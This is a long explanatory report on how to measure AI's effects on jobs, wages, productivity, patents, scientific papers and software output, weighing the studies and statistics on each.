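Wages are harder to interpret, because a company that stops hiring low-paid beginners raises its average pay without giving anyone a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. That rise is compatible with fewer openings for young workers.

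Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the payroll records are confidential, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main series on a public dashboard. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, it was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. ADP's sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

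### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Several other things affected employers in 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were about to cut back. A change to Section 174 of the US tax code stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it, which made developers more expensive to employ.

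Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each explanation. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed occupations at 18 points. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also made little difference, which suggests that neither over-hiring nor the tax change explains the whole pattern.

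That check removes young software developers from the data, so it can't show why hiring of them fell. Timing is more useful for that question. In July 2025, Congress restored the deduction for software developed in the US. If losing the deduction had been the main cause, hiring should then have begun to recover. But the overall gap for young workers kept widening until at least June 2026.

Over-hiring explains part of the drop. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then lost about 30. Roughly 13 of the points lost reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed, which the end of over-hiring wouldn't do by itself.

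Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers with degrees, the gap halved to 9 points and was only marginally significant. Graduates who missed schooling during the pandemic may be less prepared for office work, which could explain some of the gap without AI. But AI may also be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

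### Comparing employers who adopted AI with those who didn't

A more direct test is to find out which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark with the national statistics office (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). They surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. Their second survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, and compared how these changed for people who did and didn't use chatbots.

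On average, chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily and reported large gains had no measurable change in either. Employment of young Danes in occupations exposed to AI had fallen, as in the US, but it fell just as much at workplaces that hadn't encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is the best evidence so far against blaming AI for the decline.

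The records end in December 2024, before coding agents existed in their present form, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. Companies that haven't adopted AI might also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, or because competitors who use AI are taking their customers. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss any resulting fall in employment.

### Software developers

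Evidence on software jobs seems contradictory. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, found that US developer employment had reached record levels after three years of AI. But *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that on 2 October 2026, postings for software jobs on the website Indeed were 22% below their February 2020 level, while postings for all jobs were 4% above it.

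Both can be true, because employment counts everyone who has a job and advertisements mostly reflect new hiring. Employment can reach a record while hiring is weak if few people leave. *AI and Coder Employment*, by Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve, finds that employment in jobs that involve a lot of programming has kept growing, but far more slowly than before ChatGPT. These jobs make up about 3.7% of US employment, according to The Decoder. Weakness in the industries that employ programmers explains only part of the slowdown. The rest is specific to the occupation, but the 2022 tax change also affected programmers specifically, so this doesn't show that AI is the cause.

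*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI coding tools. The study used job descriptions written before GitHub Copilot existed to rate how much coding each job involved, and it separated junior from experienced staff. Quarterly hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced software engineers didn't change. Hiring fell only in jobs that were both junior and coding-heavy. The study also found evidence against two other explanations, budget cycles and general hiring freezes.

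The 40% fall in hiring applies to "compliers", the economists' term for employers whose use of the tools depended on the outside push that a study relies on, so it may not hold for other employers. A fall in hiring also takes time to change the number of people in work. Suppose a company has 100 junior engineers, 25 of whom leave or get promoted each year, and normally hires 25 to replace them. If it hires 40% fewer, it takes on 15 and ends the year with 90, a 10% drop without any layoffs.

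A drop in junior hiring is evidence that companies want fewer juniors, but it doesn't measure how much more productive the remaining engineers are. If seniors now also do the juniors' work without working longer hours, output per person has risen. However, a company could also cut hiring because it expects a productivity gain that never happens.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, about 21% of the total and up 160% from a year earlier, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

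The monthly counts of job cuts that employers blame on AI vary far more than the use of AI could. Employers blamed AI for 142 cuts in December 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). The firm counted 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Large companies' announcements probably cause the swings. In November, Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one reason. Such a plan shows what managers expect AI to do, and many of the jobs may still exist in 2029. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, warns that the count doesn't separate layoffs scheduled for the near future from later ones.

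AI's share of announced job cuts has also risen partly because other cuts fell. Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that fall came from the government, which had made unusually large cuts in 2025. AI accounts for about 13,000 of the cuts announced each month this year, which is at most roughly 1% of the well over a million people whom employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

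Employers also have reasons to name AI when something else is to blame. "We are reorganising around AI" sounds better to investors than "sales are weak" or "we hired too many people in 2021", and nobody checks the explanation. An employer who would have written "restructuring" three years ago can now write "AI" about the same cut. The payroll data fit this suspicion, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no rise in departures from AI-exposed jobs among young workers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also points out that labour-market data don't support the tally. This doesn't prove that any particular employer is misleading people.

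Since March 2025, the notice that New York State requires employers to file before a mass layoff has included a box to tick if automation or AI contributed. No employer ticked it in the first few months. That could mean AI rarely causes layoffs, but ticking the box also invites questions from officials and journalists and brings no benefit. The incentives are roughly the opposite in a statement to investors. Researchers could compare the two for the same layoff. If a company tells investors that AI made 500 jobs unnecessary but leaves the box empty for those jobs, at least one of its explanations is incomplete.

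Counts of layoffs also miss reduced hiring, which seems to be the most likely way AI has affected jobs so far. A company that decides not to hire 50 graduates has no layoffs to announce or report. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and thinks AI may be part of the reason.

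### National productivity

US figures for labour productivity, or output per hour worked, cover companies that publish nothing about their use of AI. On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020 (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Output rose 4.9% while hours worked didn't change.

These quarterly figures are annual rates, which show the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so they magnify small errors. Productivity actually rose by about 1.2% during the quarter. Nearly all the revision came from output, which statisticians had underestimated by about 0.3%, enough to add 1.2 points to growth at an annual rate. Growth was only 2.1% in the second quarter, and Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that the quarterly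 series is volatile.

Growth over the past year is a steadier guide. The revision raised it from 2.1% to 2.4%, which is close to the averages of 2.2% since 1947 and 2.3% since the end of 2019. If growth stayed at 2.4% until the end of 2029, it would still be slower than during the boom around 2000.

In the same release, productivity over the past year rose by 5.0% in corporations outside finance and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. People could quote whichever figure supports their view of AI, but the broad business figure is the obvious choice for testing a claim about the whole economy.

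### How many companies use AI, and how much it adds

The results of official surveys of AI use depend heavily on whom they ask and how. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In late 2025 it changed its question from whether they used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any part of the business. The share answering yes rose from roughly 10% to roughly 17%, mostly because of the new wording. Surveys of American workers find that close to half use AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

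The share of companies using AI can be much lower than the share of workers using it, because a bank with 100,000 employees and a shop with three each count as one company. People also use AI without their employer's involvement. In the Danish survey, about 40% of workers whose employer offered no encouragement, tools or training had used a chatbot for work, though only about 7% used one daily. Where employers offered all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. A survey of managers will miss some of this use, and a survey that asks workers whether they have ever used AI will count people who tried it once. Neither measures the adoption share, which weights people by how much they produce.

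Estimates of what AI adds to national productivity differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast Humlum and Vestergaard cite, expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. His measure is total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers or equipment can't explain. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of a 17% gain, which METR considers too high, would be about 1.6 percentage points a year if spread over the same ten years.

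The official figures could never confirm Acemoglu's forecast, because December's revision alone changed annual growth by four times the effect he predicts. They are more useful for testing the larger forecast. If AI were already adding 1.6 points a year, growth without it would be only 0.8%, about half the 1.5% of the 2010s. That is possible but unlikely, so an effect of this size probably hasn't started yet.

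People who believe AI raises productivity can answer that low measured productivity is the early dip in Syverson's J-curve and the gain is still to come. Suppose a company has 100 people who produce 100 units a week. For a year, 10 of them work out how to reorganise the business around AI, so the company produces only 90 units a week. Its measured productivity falls by 10% because the know-how those 10 people create doesn't count as output. The next year, all 100 go back to their usual work and produce 110 units a week. Measured productivity rises by about 22%, although the company is only 10% more productive than when it began.

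Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark was in the early part of this curve. Many employers had bought chatbots and run training, and about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that encouraged AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. But the evidence would look the same if the gain never came, because people might permanently spend the time they save on one task checking another. The extra tasks would then continue without any later rise in output per hour. If the J-curve applies, the work of reorganising should instead fade as output picks up.

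### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Some economists expect much more than a return to the growth rates of the 1990s. If machines could do nearly all work, including building more machines, growth might keep speeding up. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus called this an "economic singularity" and proposed six ways to check ordinary economic statistics for signs that it was approaching. He concluded that it wasn't near.

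One of his tests asks whether capital, such as machines, buildings and software, takes a growing share of national income. The reason goes back to the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between capital and labour. In the constant-elasticity formula, when capital per worker grows by a factor m, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes by the factor

m^((σ − 1)/σ).

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, doubling capital per worker halves the ratio of capital's income to labour's, because labour is the bottleneck and its pay rises. If σ is 2, doubling capital per worker raises the ratio by 41%. Economic growth can stop depending on human labour only if σ is above one, and capital's share of income would then eventually approach 100%. Nordhaus also tests for faster productivity growth, a rising ratio of capital to output, a rising share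 of information technology in capital, more growth that official accounts miss, and direct evidence that σ is above one.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses 12 indicators, including three of these tests. It leaves out the direct estimate of σ and unrecorded growth because both are hard to measure regularly. Without unrecorded growth, it can't test the J-curve. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, which might fall if each machine produced more. These were its ratings on 1 July 2026.

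| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its supply chain |

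The Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, has bet on faster productivity growth, so he had no reason to understate the evidence.

The two "strong" ratings are weaker than they sound. For each indicator, the Lab fits a trend to data that mostly run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% as mild. A series that has risen steadily for decades can therefore be rated strong without rising any faster than before. The Lab notes that both of its strong indicators are continuing their old upward trends.

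The trends are still relevant. In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. But a slow decline that began long before AI could also have produced that figure, and the share is far from zero.

Real interest rates could rise first, before the growth itself, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and will lend only at higher rates. But heavy government borrowing and a central bank fighting inflation also raise rates, and in December 2026 economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate again.

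## Patents, papers and other measures of research output

Nordhaus's tests would detect faster research only after it had changed the whole economy. Counts of patents and scientific papers measure research more directly, and both have recently reached record highs. But AI makes it easier to write a patent application or a paper, so a higher count may not mean more discoveries.

### How long a patent takes to show up

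A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention for a limited time. The applicant files a description of the invention and a list of claims that define what others may not copy. The patent office usually publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, and an examiner decides later whether to grant the patent. Patent data therefore has separate series for filings, publications and grants, and the same invention enters each at a different time.

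Patent offices count applications as they arrive, but outsiders can't see who filed most of them, or in what field, until they are published. WIPO's yearly report from November 2026 has totals for 2025, but its breakdown by technology stops at 2024, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). If a materials company adopted an AI tool in January 2026 and immediately began filing twice as many patent applications, outsiders could start reading them in mid-2027. If WIPO keeps to its timetable, it will publish the world total for 2026 in late 2027 and the 2026 figures for the company's field in late 2028.

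Grants are worse for this purpose because they depend on how fast examiners work. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) granted about 325,800 patents for inventions in 2025 and 325,600 in 2024, and the number has barely moved since 2021 (Crouch, 2025, *The Surprising Headline of 2025*). The queue of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025 (USPTO, *2025 Agency Financial Report*). By April 2026 the USPTO had cut the queue to 776,995, so grants could now rise just because examiners are catching up.

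Patents also have no attribution markers. US law accepts only people as inventors, and applicants don't normally have to say whether AI helped them. Patents about AI are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how much AI helped inventors. *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that new patents on generative AI increased more in 2024 and 2025 together than in the whole decade before. People could have made all of those inventions without AI, just as a boom in Python packages for using AI doesn't show that AI wrote them.

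### The latest filing figures

| What is counted | Latest figure | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Applications worldwide | 3.9 million in 2025 | +6% |
| International applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty | 275,900 in 2025 | +0.7% |
| US patents granted | 325,800 in 2025 | +0.1% |

Worldwide patent filings rose 6% in 2025, the fastest growth in nearly a decade (WIPO, 2026). That is only a little above the earlier trend, since filings grew 1.9-fold between 2010 and 2024, or about 4.7% a year (WIPO, *Patents highlights*). India alone accounted for about an eighth of the 2025 increase, with applications up 37.5% to 105,163.

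The number of US patent applications depends on what counts as one. WIPO counts 603,194 in 2024, while the US patent office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that the office receives about 475,000 new ones a year. WIPO's figure probably includes requests to continue an examination that has already ended, which the office doesn't treat as new filings. According to the *IFI Report*, a yearly ranking of companies by US patents, applications fell 9% in 2025 to their lowest since 2019. If the ranking dates applications by publication, most of that fall happened in filings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, before coding agents existed.

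The USPTO forecast in its budget that new patent applications would grow by 1.5% in fiscal year 2026, which gives a baseline for detecting an effect of AI that year. It also warned that such forecasts are uncertain, so growth of 3% or 4% would be little evidence of an effect.

None of these series suggests that inventors in general had become several times as productive by 2025. This is fairly good evidence that the AI tools of 2023 and 2024 did not have so large an effect, but it is almost no evidence about the tools of 2026.

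### Why China's count rose faster than its inventions

Chinese applicants filed 1.9 million of the world's 3.9 million patent applications in 2025. From about 2000, Chinese local governments paid applicants' filing fees and often added rewards for patents granted, so some applicants could profit from filing even if the invention was worthless. Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, estimated that the subsidies had raised the number of Chinese patents by more than 30%, and found signs that they had encouraged narrower claims, which are easier to get approved but protect less. In 2021 China's patent office ordered local governments to stop subsidising applications, and it has since pressed applicants to withdraw hundreds of thousands of filings that it considered abnormal.

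Dang and Motohashi also found that companies' patent counts were still correlated with their research spending, so the counts had some value. But anyone who attributed the whole rise in patents to extra invention would have considerably overestimated how much more was being invented.

One way to check is to count the more expensive international applications filed under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. Each costs thousands of dollars and lets an applicant seek protection in many countries. Applicants filed 78,648 of these at China's office in 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). That is about 4% of the number of Chinese applications, compared with about 10% for the rest of the world. Some of the difference exists because companies that sell only in China have no reason to pay for protection elsewhere. International applications have grown by an average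 of only 0.1% a year since 2020.

AI could raise patent counts as a subsidy does, by making each application cheaper to write. A company that used to file one broad patent on a new battery might now file five narrow ones on its parts. If domestic filings jump while international applications stay flat, cheaper drafting is a better explanation than faster invention.

### The study that MIT disowned

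In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company put 17% more new products into development. The best scientists reportedly gained far more than the weakest.

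The paper seemed to supply the missing evidence, a randomised experiment in real research that showed effects all the way from discovery to products. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it, and newspapers covered it. In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials research questioned how the tool worked and whether the experiment had happened, and the two economists took the concerns to MIT. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It cited student privacy rules and didn't publish its review's findings. Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then.

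Readers could have checked the reported rise in patenting against public records, even though the paper didn't name the company and nobody else had the data from its central experiment. The paper dated the tool's introduction to 2022, so patent applications from the first months were public by the time the paper appeared. Very few American companies employ a thousand materials scientists in one laboratory. A reader could have listed these companies, counted each one's published applications by filing date and looked for a jump of around 39%. Finding no jump would have been strong evidence that something was wrong, though finding one at a single company would not have confirmed the paper's other claims.

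Readers could also have asked someone in the field whether the set-up was plausible. The company would have had to give a thousand people a kind of generative model that academic researchers had only just started to publish. The paper got most of its early attention from journalists and from economists, who were well placed to judge the statistics but not the set-up.

### Papers

Papers come out much faster than patents. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields post theirs on arXiv, a free website, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) lists 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

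Submissions grew about 10% a year for eight years, then 40% a year for two. If the earlier pace had continued, there would have been about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, but the actual number was 63% higher. There is little doubt that AI caused much of the increase, and Boboris says advanced AI tools are contributing by making some parts of research faster and easier.

Volunteer moderators screen the papers for basic standards, and in September the submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv reported more "thin papers of narrow scope", along with "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026).

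Gault also wrote that computer science submissions had sextupled in two years. That is probably a mistake, because computer science already made up so much of arXiv that a sixfold rise would have exceeded the total for all subjects. Avasthi (2026) gives the sixfold figure for one category, artificial intelligence. Much of that growth may come from people moving into a fashionable subject.

### What the cap did to the count

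Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at a time. Boboris called this a "stopgap" while arXiv works out better rules. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The cap may have held back several thousand papers. Submissions usually rise from September to October. They rose by more than 15% in 2024 but only 4% in 2026, although one earlier year isn't much to compare against. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, so telescoper (2026), a blogger who writes about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

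The cap harms tests of productivity claims more than the total suggests. A scientist who goes from one paper a month to ten can now submit only two, so a tenfold gain looks like a doubling unless co-authors submit the rest. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Avasthi complains that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, instead of how much science people do. The total is still rising, so that is an overstatement for now, but it fairly describes what happens to the most prolific authors.

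The cap is also the latest of several breaks in the series. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. All of these changes should have lowered the count, but it still grew up to September.

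Journals reject more papers than arXiv does, so their decisions give a rough idea of how many of the extra papers are any good. *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025 editorial decisions rose by 43%, while desk rejections, which editors make without sending the paper to reviewers, rose by 72%. Desk rejections per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that accepted papers increased by only about 17%, or 5% a year. The additional submissions were therefore much weaker on average, unless editors became stricter because they couldn't find enough reviewers.

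Invented references are another sign of carelessness, and software can detect them. A study by Zhao and others found nearly 150,000 references to nonexistent papers in work posted to four preprint sites in 2025, according to *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*. Since these sites post hundreds of thousands of papers a year, each with dozens of references, that is probably at most about 1% of all references.

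### Do people who use AI write more papers?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tracked individual authors instead of total output. They collected 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science). To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract looked AI-assisted, then used an event study to compare adopters with similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. They left out the core fields of AI research, where output was growing anyway.

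Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to other authors. The gains were larger for people who probably write English as a second language. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 89.3% on bioRxiv, while researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained 23.7% on arXiv. This suggests that AI mostly sped up the writing in this period, because an author's first language should have mattered much less if AI had mainly sped up experiments or calculations.

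Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their design. As with coding tools, adoption dates tend to coincide with busy spells, in this case because people can be counted as adopters only when they post a paper. Detector errors make this worse. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of abstracts, someone who posted 2 papers would have about a 10% chance of being falsely counted as an adopter, and someone who posted 20 would have a 64% chance. Matching adopters with similar authors helps, but it can't correct for a burst of work that began just as the person was flagged. The researchers also couldn't tell which co-author had used AI, and they say they haven't established cause and effect.

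To test quality, they first measured how complex the writing was, using the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Complex prose is therefore no longer a reliable sign of careful work.

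This result doesn't settle whether the additional papers were worth having. Knowing how many more peer-reviewed papers each adopter produced would help answer that. In *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) counted published articles in the social and behavioural sciences and found that authors who used AI published more, in journals with slightly higher average citation rates. They also detected AI use from the text, so their study shares some of the same problems.

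Even if every author on arXiv had adopted AI and gained 36%, the total would not have reached 63% above trend. The rest must come from better models since June 2024, from new authors or from the boom in AI as a subject. The totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

### Outputs that are harder to inflate

Papers and patents are easy to produce in large numbers because people have to judge the quality of each one, and there aren't enough people to do it. Some other outputs can be tested more easily or more strictly.

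The strictest measure of research output is the machine-checked proof. A mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, and the check is equally strict however many proofs are submitted. But it doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, and anyone could run it on a million statements like "7 + 5 = 12". Much effort also goes into translating old theorems into Lean, which is useful but adds no new mathematics. And a small error in the formal statement can turn a hard problem into an easy one, so a person still has to read the statement, though not the proof.

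A list of problems written down in advance guards against trivial results, because the person who chose the problems wasn't trying to make anyone's output look large. The best-known long list is the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which collects more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. A public list still needs careful reading. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found existing papers that solved the problems, which was useful but not a discovery. AI models have since found new proofs for problems on the list.

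The number of solved problems per month is a poor measure of speed even when every solution is new. People and models solve the easiest problems first, so the rate can fall while ability rises. It can also jump because a company runs its new model on the entire list, including problems that no mathematician had spent a week on. Solving them would be an achievement, but it wouldn't show that mathematicians were doing their ordinary work faster. Companies also rarely publish their failures, so readers usually can't tell whether a model solved 10 problems in 20 attempts or in 1,000.

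A new drug entering its first trial in people is relatively hard to fake, because a company has to make the drug, test it in animals, satisfy a regulator and spend millions of dollars, and it has little reason to do this with a molecule it thinks is useless. A company can call a drug "AI-discovered" even if AI made only one minor suggestion, so counting all new drugs is safer than counting only those with that label. Even the full count is incomplete, because US law requires companies to register most later trials but not the first ones in people.

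Drugs also usually take several years to find and prepare for trials, and several more to test, and only about one in ten that enters trials reaches patients. Faster laboratory work in 2026 might therefore not raise the number of first trials until 2028 or later. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that AI-discovered drugs had a pass rate of 80–90% in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, the rate was about 40%, close to the industry's norm. These results come from small samples, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that behave like drugs and not yet at picking ones that treat a disease. They don't measure how long development took.

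## Separating AI's effect from other causes

A jump in a public indicator reflects everything that changed at the time, not just AI. To estimate AI's part, an analyst has to choose a baseline, list the other possible causes, and compare people or places with different access to AI. The analyst can also test the method on a case where AI can't have had any effect, to see whether it still produces an apparent effect.

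### Choosing a baseline

Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new iPhone apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to The Information. That implies about 128,200 in the first quarter of 2025. The table gives four guesses at how many new apps there would have been in early 2026 without AI. These are simple arithmetic on Sensor Tower's totals, not Sensor Tower's own estimates.

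| Assumption | Expected new apps | Excess | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a year earlier | 128,200 | 107,600 | 1.84 |
| The 2016–2024 decline resumes (−7.8% a year) | 118,100 | 117,700 | 2.00 |
| 2025's growth of 30% continues | 166,600 | 69,200 | 1.42 |
| Same as an average quarter of 2024 | 115,400 | 120,400 | 2.04 |

The declining baseline, which implies a fall of 7.8% in 2026, is hard to defend. That rate is the yearly average of Sensor Tower's 48% drop between 2016 and 2024, but by Appfigures' count nearly all of the drop had happened by 2018, and the number fell by only about 1% a year from then until 2024.

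A sceptic would probably pick the 30% baseline, which treats 2025's growth as normal. Claude Code and Codex both came out during 2025, and if AI caused some of that year's growth, this baseline understates AI's effect. It is still useful as a cautious estimate, because even if AI contributed nothing to growth in 2025, there were 69,200 more apps in one quarter than the baseline predicts.

Of the four baselines, the 2024 average is the most defensible for measuring the effect of coding agents, since 2024 was the last full year before they came out. But it ignores any seasonal pattern, and an older baseline gives other causes more time to build up. It also includes whatever effect chatbots and autocomplete already had, so it can't measure the effect of AI as a whole. Depending on the baseline, there were between 1.4 and 2 times as many new apps as expected, and some of that excess may have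 nothing to do with AI.

### Testing rival causes against each other

It helps to list, for each rival cause, something it predicts that AI doesn't. Appfigures partly attributes the boom in iPhone apps to TikTok marketing and subscriptions. Both would bring more paid consumer apps, but neither would do much for free Python packages, and the number of new packages on PyPI also nearly doubled in March 2026. A cause that affects both apps and packages is therefore more likely.

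AI isn't the only possible cause of the boom in new apps and packages. Programmers who can't find work may have more time to write their own. If they caused the boom, it should be concentrated in countries where software hiring fell the most, and among people with some professional experience. If AI caused it, there should also be a lot of growth among people who had never programmed. Anyone with access to publishers' locations and histories could check this.

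### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best way to rule out other causes is to find an event that changed people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to their work. At the end of March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for four weeks. Developers elsewhere kept their access.

Researchers usually study such events with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group, much as Demirer and colleagues did with matched developers. Here, developers in countries such as France provide an estimate of what would have happened in Italy anyway, for example because of Easter. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

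At least three papers have applied this method to the ban, with different results.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
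| Effect of the ban | Releases down about 50% among users with an employer or other affiliation | No overall change in output | Output down 6.4% |

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that software releases by Italian GitHub users halved for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. On a typical day only 2.4% of these users published a release, so the result rests on few events. The main results cover four measures of activity, for two groups of users and over two periods. Of those 16 estimates, only this one was statistically significant. If the ban had done nothing and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one such result. The tests overlap and releases were the researchers' preferred measure, so the real risk is lower, but it isn't small.

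*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT with a larger sample than the paper's previous version and reached a different conclusion. It found no overall effect on output, though Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active on GitHub in the two working days after the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, or that it had been distracting them.

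Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite, that novices' output fell the most when they lost access to ChatGPT. They argue that a four-day window is too short because software goes through design, coding, testing and feedback. That objection is fair, but a longer window also includes more unrelated events. Their measure of output adds up new repositories, commits and pull requests. Commits make up about 90% of the total, so the usual objections to counting commits apply.

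Both studies also calculated their margins of error as if each developer were a separate piece of evidence, but only one country banned ChatGPT. If something else kept Italians from coding that April, adding thousands more Italian developers to the sample wouldn't separate its effect from the ban's.

The ban also didn't cut off all access to AI tools. GitHub Copilot still worked in Italy, and Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped. The estimates therefore measure the effect of partly losing one tool, averaged over people who used it and people who didn't. If the people who relied on ChatGPT produced a fifth of the output, a 6.4% fall overall would mean their output fell by about a third.

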